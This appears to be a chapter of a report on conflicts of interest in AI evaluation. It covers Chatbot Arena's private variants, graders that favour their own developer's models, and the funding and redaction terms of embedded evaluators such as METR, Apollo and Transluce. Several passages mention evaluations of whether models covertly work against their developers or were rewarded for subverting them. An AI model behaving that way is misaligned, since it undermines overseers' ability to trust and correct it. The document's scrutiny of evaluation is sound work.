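A better study would have outsiders rerun each test with the developer's exact scaffold, settings and computing power. This would remove any gap in scores caused by the set-up, so a gap that remained would point to selective reporting or misconduct. The study would also include tests of dangerous skills, on which a developer may prefer a low score. Neither Epoch AI's comparison nor Donahue's does this, so the effect of a developer's stake on its published scores remains unmeasured.

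There is little data for such a study. Of the 401 models with MMLU-Pro results in *Evaluation Cards*, only 12 have both a developer's score and an outside one. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation.

Developers also publish scores for their competitors, usually in a table beside their own, and they benefit when those scores are low. In 22 of the 40 reports, the team copied some or all of these scores from other reports, so the models may have been tested under different conditions. In eight, the team reran every competing model under one set-up. *The novelty exposed* prefers this practice, because readers then know where each score came from. But rerunning also gives the developer control over its competitors' scores, and a team that has spent months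 learning how to prompt its own model is unlikely to spend as long on someone else's.

### Chatbot Arena and its critics

Chatbot Arena users grade models by voting on anonymous answers, but the organiser decides which models appear and how often, when to retire them, and which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined those decisions using records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

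To find models that developers were testing in private, the researchers collected 5,800 random match-ups in early 2025, along with the models' answers to questions about their identity. Meta's 27 variants all appeared in March, and Google had 10. Adding a separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Arena didn't require developers to publish these variants' scores. In its abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta and attributes the 27 variants to "one provider".

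The researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they couldn't say how much Meta gained. In their own trial, they entered the two identical copies, which finished 17 points apart, and two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, a model from the Canadian developer Cohere. The different versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them, though some of that 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

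Arena also showed some developers' models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's match-ups, compared with at most 22% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka. Extra votes reduce the gain from picking the luckiest variant, so the bigger advantage of appearing often is the data. A developer that serves its own model to Arena sees every question users put to it, and 7.3% of the questions asked in December 2024 were asked again word for word in January.

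To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model on data mixes that were 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the 30% version won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. Training on Arena data seems to have made the model better at pleasing Arena's users but not more knowledgeable.

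Then there are the removals. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found 205 that had almost stopped receiving votes. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear, at 88% or 89% compared with 80% for proprietary ones. This matters because of how Arena turns votes into scores. Its method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and puts the chance that i beats j at

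πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A model with strength 3 should therefore beat a model with strength 1 in three votes out of four. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, through opponents they share, but only if the questions stay much the same. Arena's questions changed. Non-English questions rose from 24% to 44% of the total between April 2023 and January 2025, and a model that was retired early was never tested on the newer mix. In a simulation with four models, retiring one of them halfway changed the final ranking. The researchers made the models' relative performance differ sharply between two types of task, so that one model might beat another 90% of the time on one type and 20% on the other. The simulation therefore shows how removals can distort a ranking, but doesn't measure how much they distorted Arena's.

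### Arena's answer, and who was asking

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected on statistical grounds that the simulated gain from private testing was far too big and that the identical copies differed only by noise. These objections are mostly sound, as the earlier calculation showed. Its other replies vary in quality.

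Arena objected that the study put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because the study counted fully open-source models, at 8.9% of the data, separately from models that release only their weights, at 29.7%. Together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer may submit as many private variants as it likes, if there is capacity, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. According to the study, Cohere had never tested privately before these experiments, and its variants on the main leaderboard numbered four. Arena's count of nine includes image models, which may explain some of the difference.

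Arena also denied having an unstated policy, pointing out that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version would explicitly say that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the existing rules hadn't made this clear. A developer that didn't know about the option couldn't use it, even if it was open to everyone.

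Arena pointed out that the training experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of questions graded by an AI model rather than by human votes. The researchers had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation holds for ordinary models but could break down for a model trained specifically on Arena's questions. So the experiment gives good reason to think that the data helps, but the doubling of the win rate shouldn't be read as a forecast for the live leaderboard.

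Arena didn't deny the unequal sampling. It said it deliberately shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. This is a reasonable aim for a product, but it fits less well with a method its organisers had proposed earlier, which would direct votes to the models whose scores were least certain.

Besides the clearer rules and the provisional scores, Arena announced that it would mark retired models. The critics had also asked it to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of private variants, perhaps to three per developer. Arena's announced plans include neither measure, though these are the ones that would stop a developer from choosing among its own results.

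The critics also had a stake, since eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. The study began after they noticed that one of those models was getting few votes. A ninth author had a post at the Allen Institute for AI, whose models Arena also showed rarely. Several of their proposed reforms, such as removing open and proprietary models at equal rates, would help companies like Cohere. They disclosed their submissions to the leaderboard at length. Much of their data was public, so others can recheck the sampling and removal figures. The count of private variants is harder to verify, but Arena didn't contest it in its reply.

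Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. That September it started selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, its funding announcement from January 2026, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. By June 2026 its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Investors had valued it at nearly $2 billion.

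This income can't explain the practices that the study criticised, because the study's data end five months before the paid service began. Something else must have led Arena to treat large developers well, perhaps the wish to keep the most popular models on the site. The study suggests that concessions to them built up gradually. But Arena has far more at stake now. Customers pay for what they use, so an unhappy developer can cut its spending quickly. Arena can't change how people vote, but it can decide how often each model appears and which results count, and those decisions are where a paying customer would most want goodwill. A new audit of sampling and removals, comparing developers that buy evaluations with those that don't, would show whether the money has made a difference.

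### AI models that grade their relatives

When an AI model grades free-text answers, it may be grading its own work or that of a closely related model. Its developer then benefits if the model prefers answers written in its own style. Nobody has to intend this bias, since a model may rate highly the kind of phrasing it would have produced itself.

*OPOR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which models write reports on public opinion online, found almost no tendency for models to favor their own reports when grading. DeepSeek-V3 gave its own reports an extra 0.03 points, and GPT-4o marked its own down by 0.02. Both effects were statistically significant, but each was less than 1% of the rating scale. The graders differed much more in strictness, with DeepSeek-V3 giving the same reports an average of 4.02 and GPT-4o an average of 3.62. On this evidence, a developer that can choose its grader gains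 much more by choosing a lenient model than by choosing one of its own.

The result covers two fairly old models and one narrow task, so it doesn't show that AI graders in general are unbiased. Self-preference is also hard to measure, because a model may rate its own answers highly when they really are better. One way round this is to have two models grade each other's work as well as their own. Suppose grader A gives A's reports 4.2 and B's 3.9, while grader B gives them 3.7 and 3.5. Both graders score A's reports higher, A by 0.3 points and B by 0.2. The 0.1-point difference between those gaps is the two models' combined self-preference, and A's greater leniency overall doesn't affect it. This assumes that the graders reward the same qualities, so a blind human rating of the same reports would be a useful additional check.

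A developer can avoid most of the problem by using a grader from a company whose models aren't in the comparison. *The Leaderboard Illusion* did this in its training experiment, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare answers from a Cohere model and a Meta model.

### A government testing another country's models

A government agency can have a stake in evaluation results even if it sells nothing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, has tested models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and runs the controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. These roles give it an interest in either finding, because a report that Chinese models lag may help American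 companies sell theirs, and a report that they are catching up may strengthen the case for tighter controls.

Other measurements also put the United States ahead, but by different amounts. SPAR estimated the American lead at the frontier at between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the method. Donahue's *About This Project* dates these figures to February 2026. An agency that wanted to report a narrow or a wide gap could do so by choosing among defensible measures, without publishing any false numbers. A finding that Chinese models are behind therefore deserves more trust than any particular estimate of the gap. The same project found no statistically significant difference in how much Chinese and American developers' published scores were inflated (p = 0.29).

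Ordinary caution about security can also lower Chinese models' scores. A model usually runs best on its developer's own servers, but evaluators are often reluctant to send secret test questions there. They may use another hosting company instead, and Epoch AI found that such companies run new models noticeably worse than established models. When it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on an American host for this reason, errors were so frequent that it settled for a random sample of 100 FrontierMath problems and retried each until it finished. Another tester might have counted the errors as failures and reported a lower score.

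Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the parts of CAISI's work that use public benchmarks. The best check on CAISI's private tests would be for a Chinese institute to run the same questions on the same models. If each side's results favored its own country's models more than the other's did, the difference would directly measure national bias.

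## Outside evaluators: who pays them, who admits them and who edits their reports

Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on DeepSeek's models, but they can't measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research unless Anthropic gives them access. For claims like that, an outside evaluator is often the only check on the developer, but it needs the developer's permission and funding, and it usually has to show the developer its report before the public sees it.

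The evidence on how these conflicts of interest affect verdicts comes from contracts, policies and evaluators' admissions. These sources can show that an evaluator was under pressure, and sometimes that it gave way to that pressure, but they seldom show how much it changed the verdict.

### Donations, fees and a customer

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, gets most of its money from donations. It names The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it declines donations from frontier developers' employees. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge customers to process.

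METR probably depends on developers less for tokens than for access to internal data and unreleased models. If a developer stopped supplying tokens, METR's donors could pay for them, but no donor could replace the data and models if the developer cut off access.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, charges for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks for a fair market rate because it wants evaluation to grow into a functioning industry. Apollo refuses work where the pay depends on the result, as well as grants and investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

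These rules exclude the arrangement in the credit-rating model, where an agency earned its fee only by offering a good rating. Without the ban on side grants, a developer could pay every evaluator the same fee and later reward the lenient ones with a donation. But an evaluator on a fixed fee still wants the next contract, so the repeat-business inequality still applies to Apollo. Recusal can't help with that, since everyone in the organisation shares the interest.

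Anthropic chose a third arrangement for the consulting firm Accenture, which it named in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic funds the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also a customer, with the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying because neither exists yet.

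Accenture takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, so it could survive losing this contract more easily than a small evaluator could survive losing its main client. The partners who run the Anthropic account may worry more about losing it. Accenture's interests as a customer are harder to assess, because a firm whose programmers rely on Claude Code would suffer if a harsh finding delayed the next version or if a dangerous version damaged its own systems.

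On the day Anthropic announced the deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its first condition is that embedded evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture fails this condition. Some signatories gain from the rule because they head organisations that compete with Accenture for this kind of work, though the rule is also standard in auditing.

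Four weeks later Anthropic published its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under these criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets them depends on how much of its work would stop if it lost Claude Code. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that METR had started to receive "employee-like access", that the biosecurity group SecureBio was also evaluating Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic was talking to several other organisations.

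### What METR conceded to keep its access

An evaluator that takes no fee can still have a lot to lose. The clearest evidence is METR's account of how it produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. The report says that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the process and smaller decisions.

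METR let any company leave silently at any point before the company approved the use of its private information. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether any others joined and left. If six companies entered such an exercise and two left after the evaluators found something alarming, the published report would cover only the four that looked best.

METR also let the companies redact or anonymise their private information, and set "a relatively high bar" for contesting what they removed. It promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report therefore omits some supporting details without saying so. Its opening statement, that no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where noted, may still be accurate, but METR decided what was important and had a reason to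 avoid disputes with the companies.

METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Any careful author would do the same. The omissions would bias the report only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, which outsiders can't check without seeing the drafts. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. That concession has a clearer drawback, because a regulator or customer might most want to know which company was doing worst.

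METR made these decisions deliberately, so they fit the account of bias as calculation better than that of bias as self-deception. They also show that V in the inequality, the value of the relationship, can be large for a judge who earns nothing from it. A nonprofit whose mission is to see inside AI companies cannot do its main work without access to them.

The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for review and approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR stands by its conclusions. It describes the pilot as a step toward a better model, but says the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

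The admissions show that the relationship changed the process and some of the wording, but not whether it changed the conclusions. One way to find out would be to give the same private evidence to a second team that had no future dealings with the companies and compare the two reports.

### Criticism that costs the developer little

METR has also published criticism of a company whose cooperation it needs. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

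Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could automate the whole process.

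METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to METR's review, so METR wrote an updated review to match the expected changes. It also published the original and recommended that readers use it. With only the updated review, the public would have seen a corrected report beside a milder review, and would not have known how weak Anthropic's first version was. Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

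The episode shows that METR will publicly criticize a developer's argument, and that Anthropic did not prevent it from doing so. It is weaker evidence that METR would publish a verdict with serious consequences for the developer. Anthropic had to repair its argument, but METR agreed with the conclusion, so the review gave the company no reason to delay a release or tighten security.

### Below 2, or about 2

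The next disagreement was over a more consequential number, an estimate of how much AI has accelerated progress. Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for research that AI has "dramatically accelerated". As Cotra (2026) summarises the definition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause. A developer that doesn't want to cross the threshold has a reason to prefer an estimate below 2.

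In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in that version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

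Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave the public only the reassuring part of an uncertain assessment. No one can measure research progress finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a symmetric standard error of 0.3, for instance, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would lower that chance, though evidently not by enough to make a figure above 2 implausible.

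METR went further on the threshold than on the wording. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This is better evidence of independence than the earlier review, because Anthropic had a practical interest in the answer. The disagreement is still hedged, since "plausible" lets Anthropic maintain that it had not crossed the threshold. By early November, the company was itself telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

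METR published its own estimate of the speed-up the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so they depended on Anthropic's records and on what its employees told them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though the article says the access exceeded METR's expectations.

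Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main analysis of benchmark scores estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. This range gave METR as much room as Anthropic to choose what to emphasise.

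Readers can't easily check either side's choice. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help its competitors speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

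Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That argument is reasonable, especially for evidence about training methods. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic know what was removed. METR could reduce the uncertainty by stating whether each redacted item pointed to a larger or smaller speed-up than the published evidence. That would reveal little to a competitor, although METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

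METR raises money to provide early warnings about dangerous AI, so its disagreements with developers aren't necessarily signs of accuracy. Some of its staff had publicly said that the speed-up was large. In July 2026, a month before the assessment began, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). The calculation used standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed. Kwa's figure also doesn't confirm METR's later one, because researcher output is a different quantity from the rate at which models improve.

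Kwa's note used public data, so Anthropic had no power to redact it. Cotra, who also works at METR but had neither joined the assessment nor seen the unredacted version, wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Kwa and Cotra were both free to publish conclusions less welcome to Anthropic than METR's official one. That suggests METR doesn't require its staff to flatter developers, but it can't show whether the official wording would have been stronger if METR had needed nothing from Anthropic.

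### OpenAI admits four evaluators

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praised OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for letting them in when no law required it.

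Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has published detailed terms for a six-week placement at OpenAI, where its staff will review the company's internal tests for problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

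OpenAI will also give Transluce at least one model that only OpenAI staff can use, but Transluce may not publish any results about such models. The public will therefore learn only about released models, even if the worst problems are in a newer one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive a complete, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. This gives the committee information that OpenAI's management can't filter, but it helps outsiders only if the committee acts on it.

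Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report before it knows how much access it will have for the second. Although it has no fee at stake, it could lose the second assessment.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, with six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is reasonable, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong, but it may also prevent Apollo from publishing a problem that an employee reveals. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and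 explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Apollo considers this right to describe its own constraints essential, and soon used it. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models could act against users. An evaluator that cared only about pleasing OpenAI would have kept quiet. Apollo's statement stops OpenAI from presenting an inconclusive report as a clean one, though it doesn't restore the missing access.

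The agreements differ mainly in what the developer can remove and what the evaluator can tell readers about the removal.

| Evaluation | What the developer can do to the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own private information, or leave silently | Which redactions METR considers highly relevant; nothing about a company that left |
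| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Request redactions of non-public information; block all results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information; decline to attest to employees' statements | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

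None of these contracts lets the developer rewrite the evaluator's conclusions, but the evidence is less well protected. A reader who sees only a conclusion has to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's stake matters more. The open letter would limit redactions to a fixed period and to specific grounds such as intellectual property, privacy and security. A time limit would help a great deal, because information that could speed up a competitor in November 2026 may be worthless two years later, and evaluators have more reason to avoid being too mild if they expect the evidence to come out eventually.

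OpenAI plans to give METR more control over its questions than Apollo will have. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo will assess four fixed claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. This follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which has evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Fixed claims make it harder to swap a difficult question for an easier one partway through, but an open-ended search can find problems that nobody thought to write a claim about.

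Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, is a different kind of evaluator. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

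### AEF-1 and its loopholes

Transluce will document the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to its *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR used the standard's checklist for its May 2026 report. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules they now use to show that they are independent, which is a conflict of interest.

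AEF-1 requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers particular ties, including whether staff working on the evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. Evaluators must also disclose equity stakes, including any that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.

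The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman is the standard's most detailed critic. His first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced the money and careers behind the Forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. The head of one member organisation, for example, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run an AI programme at a charity that funds such groups. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He read its 19 pages and published a list of loopholes on 3 December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

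His first objection is that the employment question covers only the present. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". He cites an evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while METR's checklist recorded "no" for simultaneous employment. The objection is correct. Scientific journals commonly ask about the recent past, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

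AEF-1 as a whole is somewhat stricter, because its general clause requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a possible job with the developer is plainly one. METR did disclose the talks in the disclosure section of its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. But disclosure didn't remove the evaluator's reason to please a future employer. Apollo's recusal policy might not have helped either, unless Apollo counts a job offer as a financial interest.

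Under the general clause, evaluators decide which ties are relevant, and they may decide badly. Bak-Coleman points out that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the May 2026 report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. In another case, someone who had consulted for OpenAI on GPT-4o later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of that model. A former employee may feel loyalty or resentment, or may simply know where to look, so it is hard to say how these ties would affect a verdict. A question about ties in the past four years would at least let readers consider them, and evaluators could answer it in a few lines.

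Bak-Coleman next objects that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by the developer's competitors. Read literally, the clause does leave that gap. His example is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investment alone doesn't prove it. The stake would give Goodfire a reason to judge OpenAI harshly, while the contract and a possible sale give it reasons to be lenient. These incentives may not cancel out. American heart-disease guideline panels let experts with ties to a competitor join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations, and evaluators could adopt a similar rule.

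Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't address the leverage developers have over current evaluations because they control future access. METR's admissions about the May report support this. A disclosure form wouldn't solve the problem, since readers already know that METR wants to be invited back. The Forum comes closer to a solution in its open letter, which asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation and to arrange funding that would continue after an unflattering report. However, these protections depend on developers, so an evaluator can't secure them by completing its own checklist.

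The objection about donors is the hardest to assess. AEF-1's ban on control applies to the developer, so a philanthropist who owns a large share of a developer can fund its evaluator without breaking the ban. Only the general clause might require the evaluator to mention the shares. METR refuses donations from AI companies' employees, but this doesn't rule out donations from investors. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' owners funded the charities that paid for oil companies' inspectors.

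The comparison makes a fair point about appearances, but it is incomplete as evidence of biased verdicts because it maps ties without checking whether evaluators with more of them write different reports from those with fewer. Many of these donors give because they fear what AI might do, so their money could push evaluators toward alarm as easily as toward reassurance. METR also has many donors, so it could withstand losing one more easily than an evaluator with a single donor could.

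In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman applies this test to the donors and thinks they fail it. The test's weakness is that staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction. They could instead publish the details and let real outsiders react. METR already names many of its donors but does not disclose what the largest of them own. Such disclosure will matter more after Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, because many more of the people who fund evaluators will be able to buy a stake in a company those evaluators judge.

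## Contests and proofs: when the entrant or sponsor arranges the judging

Unlike a confidential evaluation, a public contest lets anyone see who won, but its sponsor can still influence the conditions. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. IBM built the machine, staged the match and put up the $1.1 million in prize money. An outside arbiter supervised the games and spectators followed every move, so IBM could not falsify the score or hide a loss. But the rules let its engineers adjust the program between games, and Kasparov had no chance to study the machine's recent games beforehand.

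After losing the second game, Kasparov suspected that a human had helped Deep Blue and asked for the machine's logs. IBM refused at the time but published them later, and nobody has shown that a human intervened. IBM also turned down a rematch and retired Deep Blue. The machine had lost to Kasparov in 1996, so IBM stopped playing right after its first match win. This resembles best-of-N reporting, because a company that decides when to stop can end on a good result.

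### Two gold medals in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems worth seven points each, and its own officials, called coordinators, decide the marks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced in July 2025 that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO's problems, just enough for gold. The coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI arranged its own grading.

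In an announcement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI said that three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on a score. A reposted news report, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, says that OpenAI organised this panel and that the grading was blind. Blinding can't have achieved much unless the panel also received proofs from other sources, because otherwise the graders would have known whose proofs they were grading.

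The score was exactly on the gold threshold, so losing one point would have meant silver. If a strict marker took a point off one in every twenty proofs that look complete, the chance of losing at least one point over five proofs would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. DeepMind faced that risk under the official marking scheme, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI's graders had to decide for themselves what counted as a complete proof. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's team, said at the time that nobody could claim a medal without the official scheme. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right that the scheme matters when one point decides the medal. But OpenAI posted its proofs online, so any mathematician could mark them again.

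The IMO coordinators who did the official grading could certify only the proofs they received, so they would not have known if a company had run its model fifty times and handed in the best set. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, whether humans took part and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

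Either company could probably have kept a failure quiet. The IMO said that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems (Himalaya Times, 2025). OpenAI had the most freedom to stay silent, because nobody was waiting for its score. It was not among the companies that cooperated with the IMO on testing, according to the blog post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

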